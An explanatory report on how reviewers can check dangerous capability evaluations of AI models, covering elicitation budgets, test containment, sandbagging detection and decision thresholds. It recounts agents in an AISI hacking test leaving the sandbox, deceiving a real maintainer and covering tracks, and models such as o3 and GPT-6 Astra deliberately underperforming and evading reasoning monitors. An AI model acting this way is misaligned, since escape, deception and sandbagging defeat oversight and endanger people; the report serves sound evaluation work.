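The model solved 24 tasks with 100 million tokens per task, which is below the developer's limit of 25. But it solved four more tasks after the last increase in budget, and the attacker could afford 400 million tokens per task, so the developer can't rule out that the attacker would reach 25. The developer could run the test at 400 million tokens or treat the model as dangerous. Stopping at 100 million would have been much easier to defend if the model had solved 20 tasks at both 10 million and 100 million tokens.

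A curve can flatten because of a limit in the harness rather than in the model. If the harness loses track of the model's earlier work after 10 million tokens, a larger budget won't help, but a better harness might. The reviewer should therefore read some transcripts from the part of the curve where the score stopped rising.

### How much effort is enough

In tests for misuse, the right amount of effort depends on the attacker's skill, money and time. OpenAI warns that too small a budget can hide a successful attack, while too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe the problem is. A developer worried about a lone novice doesn't need to give the model a harness that took ten engineers a year to build, unless a novice could download a harness like that.

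A reviewer can ask the developer to write down the attacker's budget and skill, and then compare them with what the evaluators used. The budget converts fairly easily into tokens or attempts, though prices will probably fall, which would let the same attacker buy more. Skill is harder to compare. One approach is to record who worked on the harness and for how long, and ask a specialist whether the attacker could do as well.

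Matching a wealthy attacker's spending on every task may cost too much. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluators need a large sample to measure a model's average performance, but not to find what it can do at its best. They report that Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Evaluators could likewise reserve the largest budgets for a few of the hardest tasks. AISI already does this and is also trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs.

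Evaluators also have to decide what to do about tools that don't exist yet. Someone may release a better harness a month after the test that lets the model do things the evaluators never saw. METR's guidelines therefore aim to measure what a model could do with plausible later improvements. The evaluators declare that any safety margin they add is large enough. METR suggests checking this afterwards by asking another team to improve on the result and by comparing the prediction with what the model could do later.

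In advice from October 2024, AISI instead included new agent frameworks and new elicitation methods among the reasons to test a model again. Retesting replaces a guess with a measurement, so the developer doesn't have to restrict a model because of tools that may never appear. But it works only if somebody does the retest and the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it, so a firm commitment to retest may be enough. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither after release, so its evaluation needs a margin for later improvements. Nobody has a reliable way to set that margin, but AISI's jump from 2 hours to 14 shows that more computing power alone can make a large difference.

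### Published studies that test weak models

A developer may also support a rule-out claim with published research, such as a study in which AI gave people little useful help. The reviewer then has to check the elicitation in that study too. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for academic papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They found 18,574 that met their criteria, and could measure how far the tested models were behind the frontier in 12,668 of them.

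On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, the median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The gap between the tested models and the best available one was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Most papers didn't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The gap may be smaller here because the estimated dates for the other papers are too late, or because researchers who record the date also choose models more carefully.

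Many papers also left out how the researchers had used the model. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

Small weaknesses in a test can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of the test each preserved 95% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, only 63% would remain. They acknowledge that real effects aren't independent, since a strong feature can make up for a weak one.

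The audit didn't cover dangerous capability evaluations. It also didn't repeat any study with a better model, so it can't show how many conclusions were wrong. It still gives reviewers a reason to check the model, the date and the settings before accepting a published result as evidence about a new model.

### The cost of realism

A test that gives a model everything an attacker would have can also put other people at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in July in which AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, partly to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents left the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

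In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real harm.

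The agents were trying to solve their assigned task. Errors in some of the prompts had led them to believe that no solution existed within the permitted network, but in other runs an agent went outside it even with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people or attack real systems. AISI also had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect unusual traffic until 28 July. Staff then stopped the tests within an hour.

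The incident also affected the quality of the test. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. An evaluator who counted those runs as independent would have misjudged how often a model could succeed alone.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and could then resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and AISI said it would add checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. After agents testing its models went beyond their limits, OpenAI also promised to review outside evaluators' requests for internet access and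 their conditions for stopping a test, CyberScoop reported.

Tighter controls can make a test less realistic. If an agent can't download a tool that an attacker would have, its failure is weaker evidence that the attacker would fail. Evaluators can reduce this problem by putting copies of useful software inside the test network. The reviewer should ask what the agent still lacked and whether that could explain any of its failures.

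A methodology review should cover containment before testing begins. The reviewer can ask which outside systems the agent can reach, why it needs each one, and whether anything it leaves behind could affect another run. Someone with the authority to stop the agent should be watching it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends limiting an agent's permissions, giving it login credentials that expire quickly, and testing the emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is especially relevant to capability tests because the evaluators may have removed those safeguards.

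## Checking for deliberate underperformance

Better prompts, tools and budgets may not help if a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. OpenAI describes sandbagging as a strategy for when doing well would conflict with some objective, for example because a high score might lead to retraining. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers that look ordinary, so it can score the same as a model without the skill.

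### Other causes of a low score

A model that fails to explain why a virology experiment went wrong may have refused, run out of tokens or not known the answer. It may also have sandbagged, meaning it could have answered correctly but gave a wrong answer on purpose.

Refusals are the easiest of these to correct for, because graders can usually see them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge about biological threats. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, the score rose to 90%, above the company's indicative threshold of 80%. Evaluators can't make this correction for sandbagging, because they don't know which wrong answers are deliberate, and counting every wrong answer as a success would give every model a score of 100%.

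Something close to sandbagging can also arise by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, points out that a failed attempt to remove a dangerous skill may leave the skill in place but hide it during tests. A rule-out claim could then be wrong even if the model did not underperform deliberately.

A developer that wants a low score can get one even if the model doesn't hold back. It can give the model a small budget, stop improving the prompts early or leave out the best run. Checks for sandbagging won't reveal this, since the model may be doing its best in a poor test. The reviewer has to look for it in the log of runs and the list of rejected setups.

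### Why evaluation awareness matters on its own

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave the model o3 a chemistry test. A hidden note said that models with high scores would be deleted. O'Brien recounts in *Evaluation Awareness* that o3 worked out the correct answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

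A model has to recognise tests to sandbag only on them, so evaluators also measure evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may not underperform on it. But if the model usually recognises tests, evaluators have mostly seen how it behaves when it does, and have to assume that it behaves the same way when it doesn't.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between the two situations the Evaluation Differential:

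Evaluation Differential = score in test-like settings − score in ordinary use

In an invented example, a developer treats a model as dangerous if it can solve more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 40% in the test. If its Evaluation Differential is −20 percentage points, it would solve 40 − (−20) = 60% in ordinary use, so the rule-out claim would be false.

Running the same test more often won't reveal deliberate underperformance. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't identify the difference between a model's performance in tests and in ordinary settings. For instance, over an equal mix of the two settings, a model that solves every task in ordinary settings and none in tests has the same average as a model that solves half the tasks in each. Evaluators have to compare the settings directly. That is difficult for dangerous capabilities because few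 ordinary users ask for help with a weapon, so almost any such request may look like a test to the model.

Models also recognise more tests than they mention. O'Brien reports that in AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, Anthropic has found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in one programming benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

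A fall in visible bad behaviour can be ambiguous. After assessing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

### Changing what a high score leads to

Evaluators can look for sandbagging by giving a model the same questions under two conditions. In the first, a high score has no stated consequence. In the second, the model is told that a high score could lead to something it has a reason to avoid, such as losing the skill being tested. If its score is lower in the second condition, it could have done better there.

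A test for deliberate underperformance can use harmless questions. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares a plain version of a task with one in which a note presents the task as part of a fictional dangerous capability evaluation. Using harmless questions makes refusals less likely to confuse the result, but a model might treat a real question about weapons differently.

Apollo Research has found sandbagging this way in GPT-5. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals testers gave GPT-5 in its instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved, so the result doesn't show how often it would sandbag without such a goal.

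Apollo tested GPT-5.5 in situations where high scores might lead to the model losing capabilities or not being deployed. According to OpenAI's system card, it was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that didn't sandbag on any task of this kind. GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly on two of the tests, with and without that threat. On a third, where it had an incentive to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%.

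But in 52% of that third test's samples that included the threat, GPT-5.5's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment evaluation, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. In some samples, the reasoning explicitly described the test as a sandbagging or deception test. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it recognized what Apollo was testing.

The figures limit how much stated awareness could explain. If the score and the awareness rate cover the same samples, the model answered about 99% correctly in the 48% without moderate or stronger signs of awareness, even if every error fell in that group. This doesn't rule out awareness that the model never wrote down. The gap between 52% and 0% also shows a weakness in the method, since the threat itself seems to have revealed to the model that it was being tested.

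Apollo's result is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 did not hide its ability on those questions, but weaker evidence about a biology or hacking evaluation. A reviewer can ask the developer to run the dangerous capability test itself under paired conditions, with the threat mentioned less conspicuously. A third condition, with a harmless note of the same length, helps catch false alarms. If the harmless note lowers the score just as much, the extra text is probably distracting the model. The model might also read the threat as a hint that the user wants a low score, and a reviewer would probably have to read the model's reasoning to find this out.

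### AISI's auditing game

To test detection methods, evaluators need models they know are underperforming. Taylor and colleagues set up a game in which one team prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three harmless ones. A second team had to identify the two without knowing how the first team had made them. They had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which they could also fine-tune the models.

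They correctly classified one model out of five in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase they were confident that only a model called Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. They had flagged all three harmless models.

The investigators had done better in an easier practice game. They identified one of two sandbagging models from transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other through prompting, and made no false accusations. The main game was deliberately hard and had one team of investigators and only five models, so it can show that a method may fail but not how often.

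### Reading the model's reasoning

A reasoning trace can provide direct evidence of sandbagging, as it did when o3 worked out the right chemistry answers and then submitted wrong ones. It can also help distinguish sandbagging from honest mistakes. A trace without such evidence is much less informative, because the model may be able to underperform deliberately without writing down a plan.

In AISI's game, the investigators found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts but a lot in those of the harmless models. An automated tool flagged one harmless model's score of 49.9% as possibly deliberate because it was so close to 50%. Another harmless model was a copy, padded to look larger, of a small model that the investigators already knew to be honest. They expected a larger model to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked suspicious, and they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%,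 though the rules of the game encouraged extreme estimates.

Reasoning traces have since become less reliable evidence of underperformance for at least one leading model. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests and hide it. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning missed most of the questions on which Astra had underperformed, though the same kind of monitor had caught nearly all such questions for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

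Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows what it can do rather than what it tends to do. When OpenAI told it only to underperform and mentioned that its reasoning was monitored, it didn't hide the sandbagging. But Astra also needs to write down less of its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Prior exposure to some of the problems may have inflated Astra's figure.

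Other signs in a model's output are also weak evidence. The investigators in AISI's game looked for prompts that raised scores by an unusual amount, but unrelated text sometimes helped harmless models as much as it helped the sandbaggers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) studies patterns in multiple-choice answers and warns against using the signal it describes as the only indicator of sandbagging.

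### Fine-tuning and held-out tests

Fine-tuning worked best in the game. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of a task brought out its full performance on other examples of that task. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose on many tests. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The investigators didn't have time to train it on one of those, and training it on other tasks didn't expose it. They had correctly suspected Oak in the first phase, but they then lowered their estimate of the chance that it was sandbagging and reached the wrong conclusion.

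Taylor and colleagues later found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, although Oak had been deliberately underperforming by only 13. The size of a gain therefore doesn't show how much a model was underperforming.

Honest models can also improve after seeing a demonstration. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions after one demonstration. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, but only because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the moves in the demonstration.

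In a hypothetical case, a developer says it will treat a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 50 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks. The model solves 30. After fine-tuning on ten worked solutions, it solves 58 of the same 100 tasks, none of which were in its training. The model may have had the ability all along, or it may have learned something from the solutions, and a control can help distinguish the two.

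The developer can find out more by splitting the 100 tasks in advance into 50 that use techniques explained in the worked solutions and 50 that need knowledge the solutions don't contain. The developer also chooses a comparison model that started with the same score and that it has good reason to think is honest, and gives that model the same training.

| Tasks solved out of 50 (invented) | Before training | After, if the ability was already there | After, if the model learned it |
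|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model, techniques in the solutions | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| Tested model, other knowledge | 15 | 29 | 15 |
| Comparison model, techniques in the solutions | 15 | 17 | 41 |
| Comparison model, other knowledge | 15 | 16 | 16 |

The tested model solves 58 tasks after training in both cases, but the second half of the tasks requires knowledge that the ten solutions don't contain. A large gain on that half therefore suggests that the model already had the knowledge. The comparison model's gain shows how much a model learns from the same training when it isn't deliberately underperforming. If the tested model improves only on the first half, and the comparison model improves about as much, learning is the better explanation.

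A gain on the second half doesn't prove sandbagging, because the training may have fixed an ordinary elicitation problem, such as a misunderstood answer format. This makes no difference to the rule-out claim, since in both cases the model could do the tasks and the original test missed it. Even new learning matters if the attacker in the threat scenario could do the same fine-tuning. A lack of improvement on the second half doesn't rule out sandbagging either, because the model might underperform only on certain subjects, as Oak did.

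Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look into using this training to remove possible sandbagging from dangerous capability evaluations, instead of relying on detection. A reviewer should check that the training covered each type of task in the evaluation. In AISI's game, training a model only to stop refusing did not bring out hidden performance and usually lowered scores.

Good demonstrations may not exist for open-ended work such as research, and another model's solutions may disrupt how a reasoning model works. A model might also do well during training to avoid further changes and then underperform elsewhere. Sandbagging may have been easier to train out of the models in the game than out of a model with its own reasons for hiding an ability.

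### Related models and internal activity

A developer can also compare a new model with its predecessor, with a smaller model from the same family, or with an earlier version of the same model. An unexplained drop in scores that appears only on dangerous tasks deserves investigation. AISI's investigators couldn't compare the five models with their originals, which would have been the most useful comparison, because the game's rules barred them from working out which originals the models came from. A developer has the earlier versions of its own models, so this check can probably be more useful than the game suggests.

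A drop may still have an innocent cause, such as new refusals or damage from later training. Larger models don't always score higher either. The small reference model in AISI's game scored 97% at tic-tac-toe and beat some much larger models. The comparison fails if the earlier model was underperforming too.

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns associated with deception. Probes gave the best evidence in the first phase of the game, with raised readings for Cedar on many tests. But they didn't detect Oak's sandbagging, and they reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct warning about Cedar.

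*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes similar problems, with probes performing differently from one model to another and generalising poorly across types of deception. After AISI's game, the researchers also tried adding random noise to the models, which can sometimes disrupt sandbagging and raise a score. Scores rose slightly more when the models were sandbagging, but not consistently enough to identify them. A reviewer should treat a positive result from either method as a reason to investigate further, and give little weight to a negative result unless the method has worked on similar models.

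### How serious the risk is now

There is a reasonable case that sandbagging is still a small risk. GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when it had an incentive not to, and Astra hid its sandbagging only when told to. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that models of the time probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they couldn't be sure. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially more likely to cause a catastrophe by scheming than the models Apollo compared it with.

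*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers told models to aim for particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to such instructions. The report concludes that this behaviour undermines the validity of safety audits, but the experiment alone does not support so strong a conclusion, because a model that lowers its score on request may never do so unprompted.

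Apollo's assessment of Astra is better evidence for the worry. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and said the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Transformer, a news outlet, adds that the true rate of awareness may be higher because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models.

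The disagreement is largely about how often a capable model would sandbag without anyone noticing. Undetected sandbagging, like a route to harm that avoids the tested skill, causes misses that better prompting can't prevent. If it happened 1% of the time, weak prompting would probably be a bigger concern, but at 30% it could easily be the main reason for missing a dangerous capability. Nobody has measured this rate for a current model. The lack of known cases suggests the rate is low, but this is weaker evidence for Astra than for earlier models, because OpenAI's monitors would probably miss such cases. Until detection improves, a rule-out claim for a model like Astra should depend more on fine-tuning than on clean reasoning traces.

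### What a reviewer can conclude

A reviewer can't certify that a model didn't sandbag, but can say which kinds of sandbagging the design would have caught. For example, they might write that fine-tuning would probably have exposed a model that underperformed on all of the laboratory tasks, but not one that underperformed only on tasks about a particular pathogen.

To support even that statement, the developer should try its checks on models it knows are underperforming and on honest models with similar scores. The people running the checks shouldn't know which are which. A clean result means little if the checks catch few of the underperforming models, and so does an alarm if they flag many of the honest ones.

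In AISI's main game, fine-tuning on the right task brought out the hidden ability of both sandbagging models. But two successes out of two are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that fails on up to 78% of such models. The reviewer should therefore report how many underperforming models the developer used, how they behaved, and how closely they resembled the model under review.

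## Checking the threshold, the sample size and the decision rule

Even if the evaluators chose a good task, tried hard to draw out the model's best performance and found no sandbagging, they still need a rule for turning the score into a release decision. A reviewer has to check that they wrote this rule down before they saw the results.

A complete decision rule has a threshold in words, a score that stands for it and an action that follows. In a hypothetical rule for a hacking evaluation, the threshold is that the model could break into a well-defended company network without human help. The evaluators will treat it as crossed if the model solves at least 25 of 50 tasks. In that case, the company won't release the model until its safeguards have withstood a month of attacks by outside experts.

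Developers often publish a threshold without saying what score would cross it or what they would do then. Without a score, almost any result can count as below the threshold, and without a planned action, a model can cross it and nothing has to change. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want developers to pair each measure of risk with a measure of the safeguards that level of risk requires. In the hacking example, a company might sell a model that solves 25 tasks only if its monitoring catches 99% of attempted attacks in testing. If the monitoring catches fewer, the company should pause development or deployment until it reaches 99%.

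### Where the cut-off comes from

Evaluators can derive a cut-off from human experts' scores, an earlier model or an estimate of risk, then may lower it to leave a safety margin. Each method involves choices that someone who already knows the model's score can revisit.

An expert baseline depends on who took the test and which of them the model has to beat. In the gpt-oss evaluation, OpenAI's indicative threshold on one biology test was the 80th percentile of 12 experts, which is close to the third-best score. With so few people, chance can shift the threshold a lot. If the 12 were a random sample, there would be about an 11% chance that the third-best was in the top tenth of all such experts, and the model would then have to do unusually well to reach the threshold. The choice of percentile can also change the result. By OpenAI's published figures, a model that scored 50% on ProtocolQA would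 beat the median expert (42%) but not the 80th percentile (54%), so a developer who chose the percentile after seeing the score could reach either verdict.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one takes little work, and it is reasonable if people have used the earlier one widely without serious harm. But if each release may score up to 4 points above the last, the sixth release after the original can score 24 points above it without breaking the rule. After seeing the results, a developer can also choose a more capable model for the comparison, perhaps a competitor's. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

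A risk estimate works backwards from the harm to a test score. Suppose a developer will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that somebody carries out an attack with the model's help, and expects 20 serious attempts a year. Each attempt can then have at most about a 1-in-20,000 chance of success. If the developer later lowers its forecast to five attempts a year, the permitted chance quadruples, although neither the model nor the test has changed. Converting that chance into a test score takes more guesswork, but the guesses are visible, and a reviewer can ask a specialist about each one.

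A safety margin allows for what the test may have missed. If real concern starts at 30 tasks out of 50, the evaluators might set the cut-off at 25. The margin is lost if the model solves 27 and the developer argues that 27 is less than 30. So the reviewer should ask for both numbers, and the reason for the gap, before the test.

### How well developers justify their thresholds

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. Even a framework that matched the best company on every criterion would score only 39% on that part, compared with 75% on governance.

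No company scored 25% or higher on defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which left the decision to the company.

The scores have two limitations. The team took its benchmark from an earlier proposal that one of its members had led, and it assessed whether a commitment appeared in the document, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could make careful decisions and still score badly. The low scores do show that an outsider usually can't predict from a framework what the company will do, or tell afterwards whether it did what it promised. This matters legally in California, where a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, because a vaguer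 threshold makes a violation harder to prove.

Some of these frameworks have changed since. Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, so the 34% for Anthropic describes a version it no longer uses. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

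Developers can change a threshold's wording as well as its number. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the weapons threshold used to cover models that could significantly help an attacker, and now covers models that could functionally substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic judged that its models did not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about examining only that scenario, since a model might help in other ways.

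Anthropic disclosed the change, which is better than the unexplained revisions that Stelling and colleagues found in some frameworks. But readers can't tell from the disclosure whether the change altered the verdict. When a developer rewords a threshold, a reviewer can ask it to judge the current model under both versions. The developer has to defend the rewording itself if the verdicts differ; otherwise, the rewording made no difference this time.

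### How many failures are enough

A model that fails ten times out of ten may seem incapable, but ten attempts are very few. If a model fails every one of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten attempts, this comes to about 26%. A model with that success rate would fail all ten attempts about 5% of the time. An attacker who used it for five attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

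| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten failures caused by the same broken tool provide no more evidence than one. The limit also applies only to the task the model attempted, so 299 failures at one laboratory problem are little evidence about another. To support a claim about a type of work, the evaluators need many different tasks of that type.

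The same uncertainty affects scores in the middle of the range. Suppose the cut-off is 50% and the model answers 21 of 50 questions correctly, or 42%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 56%, so the model's true ability could be above the cut-off. With 84 of 200 questions correct, the score would still be 42%, but the interval would be about 35% to 49%. Evaluators therefore need to specify whether a rule such as "below 50%" applies to the score or to the top of the interval. For a rule-out claim, it should apply to the top of the interval.

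### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Uplift studies need more people than most evaluators expect. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone, and the evaluators want to know whether a model raises that to 25%. With the formula used earlier for drug trials, a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, the study needs

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.10)² ≈ 97

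or about 100 in each group. A study with 20 people per group would detect the same rise at best about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the evaluators run the small study anyway. Two of the 20 people without the model succeed, and five of the 20 with it. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a developer could truthfully report that the study found no significant uplift. But the success rate rose from 10% to 25%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. With so few participants, the study could not reliably detect an increase of the size observed or rule out a much larger one.

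This rule also rewards small studies, since the fewer people a developer recruits, the more likely it is to find no significant difference. A better test is whether the upper end of the confidence interval falls below a limit set in advance, like the margin in a noninferiority trial. A small study has a wide interval and will usually fail this test, so a developer that wants to pass has a reason to run a larger one.

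Excluding a smaller rise in the success rate requires many more participants. If the model makes no difference and 10% of each group succeeds, the developer needs about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of excluding a rise of more than 10 percentage points, and about 560 per group to exclude a rise of more than 5. Few developers will recruit that many people for every model, so most uplift studies can support only a modest claim.

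The limit also has to specify whether it is a ratio or a difference in percentage points, because a developer that hasn't chosen in advance can report whichever looks better. The result of the 2025 laboratory trial was compatible with AI multiplying novices' success rate by up to 2.6, but by a rough calculation, the same data excluded a rise of more than about 7 percentage points. The ratio matters more if thousands of people might try, because even a small success rate then produces some successes. The percentage points are probably more relevant if the scenario is a single novice.

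### When several tests disagree

Most developers run several tests for each danger and need a rule for combining the results. Suppose there are three tests with independent errors, and each misses 30% of the models that have the capability and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't.

| Rule for treating the model as dangerous (invented figures) | Capable models missed | Incapable models flagged |
|---|---|---|
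| Any one test reaches its cut-off | 3% | 14% |
| At least two tests do | 22% | 0.7% |
| All three do | 66% | 0.01% |

The tests are identical in every row, but the miss rate rises from 3% to 66% as the combining rule changes. A reviewer who carefully examined each test but not the combining rule could miss the evaluation's biggest weakness. Real tests also tend to share faults, such as the same weak harness, so letting any single test act as the trigger will usually help less than the table suggests.

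If a developer hasn't disclosed its rule for combining scores into a verdict, as OpenAI hadn't for gpt-oss, a reviewer can ask two of its staff to each apply the rule to the same few made-up sets of scores. If they reach different verdicts, the developer doesn't yet have a rule.

### A survey with no answer below 50%

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic used a weak measure to conclude that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. Most of its tests for this were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to tell them apart. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

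The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly, then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more sceptical on reflection, and that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

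That was not quite accurate, because one of the five people had never directly answered the question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true, but the answer to the original question is still missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

Even a unanimous result would have provided little evidence that the risk was very low, because all 16 people would have given the same answer whether they put the chance at 40% or 0.1%.

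Agreement among the 16 people is little reason to lower the figure, because they worked at the same company, used the same model and probably shared many of the same blind spots. If each answer were independent evidence, a lot of mild scepticism could add up to near certainty. The upper-limit formula doesn't help either. No worrying answers among 16 would give a limit of 17%, but that is a limit on the share of staff who would give a worrying answer, not on the chance that the model can do the job.

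The follow-up made the result harder to interpret because it could change the count in only one direction. Some of the five may well have misread the question, but some of the other 11 may have too, and nobody checked. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, though METR saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up with everyone, or with a random sample from both groups, would have been fairer.

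The wording also favoured one answer. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level at stake, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these smaller problems than the missing low-probability option. Based on its own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, it also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately. It was especially sceptical that they could judge the limits of a model they had barely used.

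There was also a gap between the threshold and the harm. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for every other field, reasoning that it understands AI research best. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, such as a comparison of models' performance with that of experts in different sciences. METR's objection about speed-ups short of full automation concerned the same gap, because AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

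METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. A reviewer has to be willing to accept a conclusion while saying that the evidence given for it is inadequate, because a developer that has learned to rely on a weak survey may use it again on the next model, which may be more capable.

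The changes that METR suggested are easy to make. Anthropic could let staff enter any percentage, or add an option for a chance below 1%. It could also survey more people, report how long they had used the model and word the questions neutrally. A better survey would still measure opinion, so METR also recommended tracking figures that might reveal a change earlier, such as how efficiently new algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on research.

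### The early warning threshold

Anthropic's August report, which covered its models as of 15 July 2026, used a threshold based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and the speed-up must be plausibly attributable to AI doing AI research, not to more computing power or other inputs. This threshold covers the gap in the February argument, because the pace of progress can double long before AI replaces every researcher.

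Anthropic regards the doubling as a possible early warning of a much larger danger. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the danger is that AI-driven research could multiply the effective scale of AI systems by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

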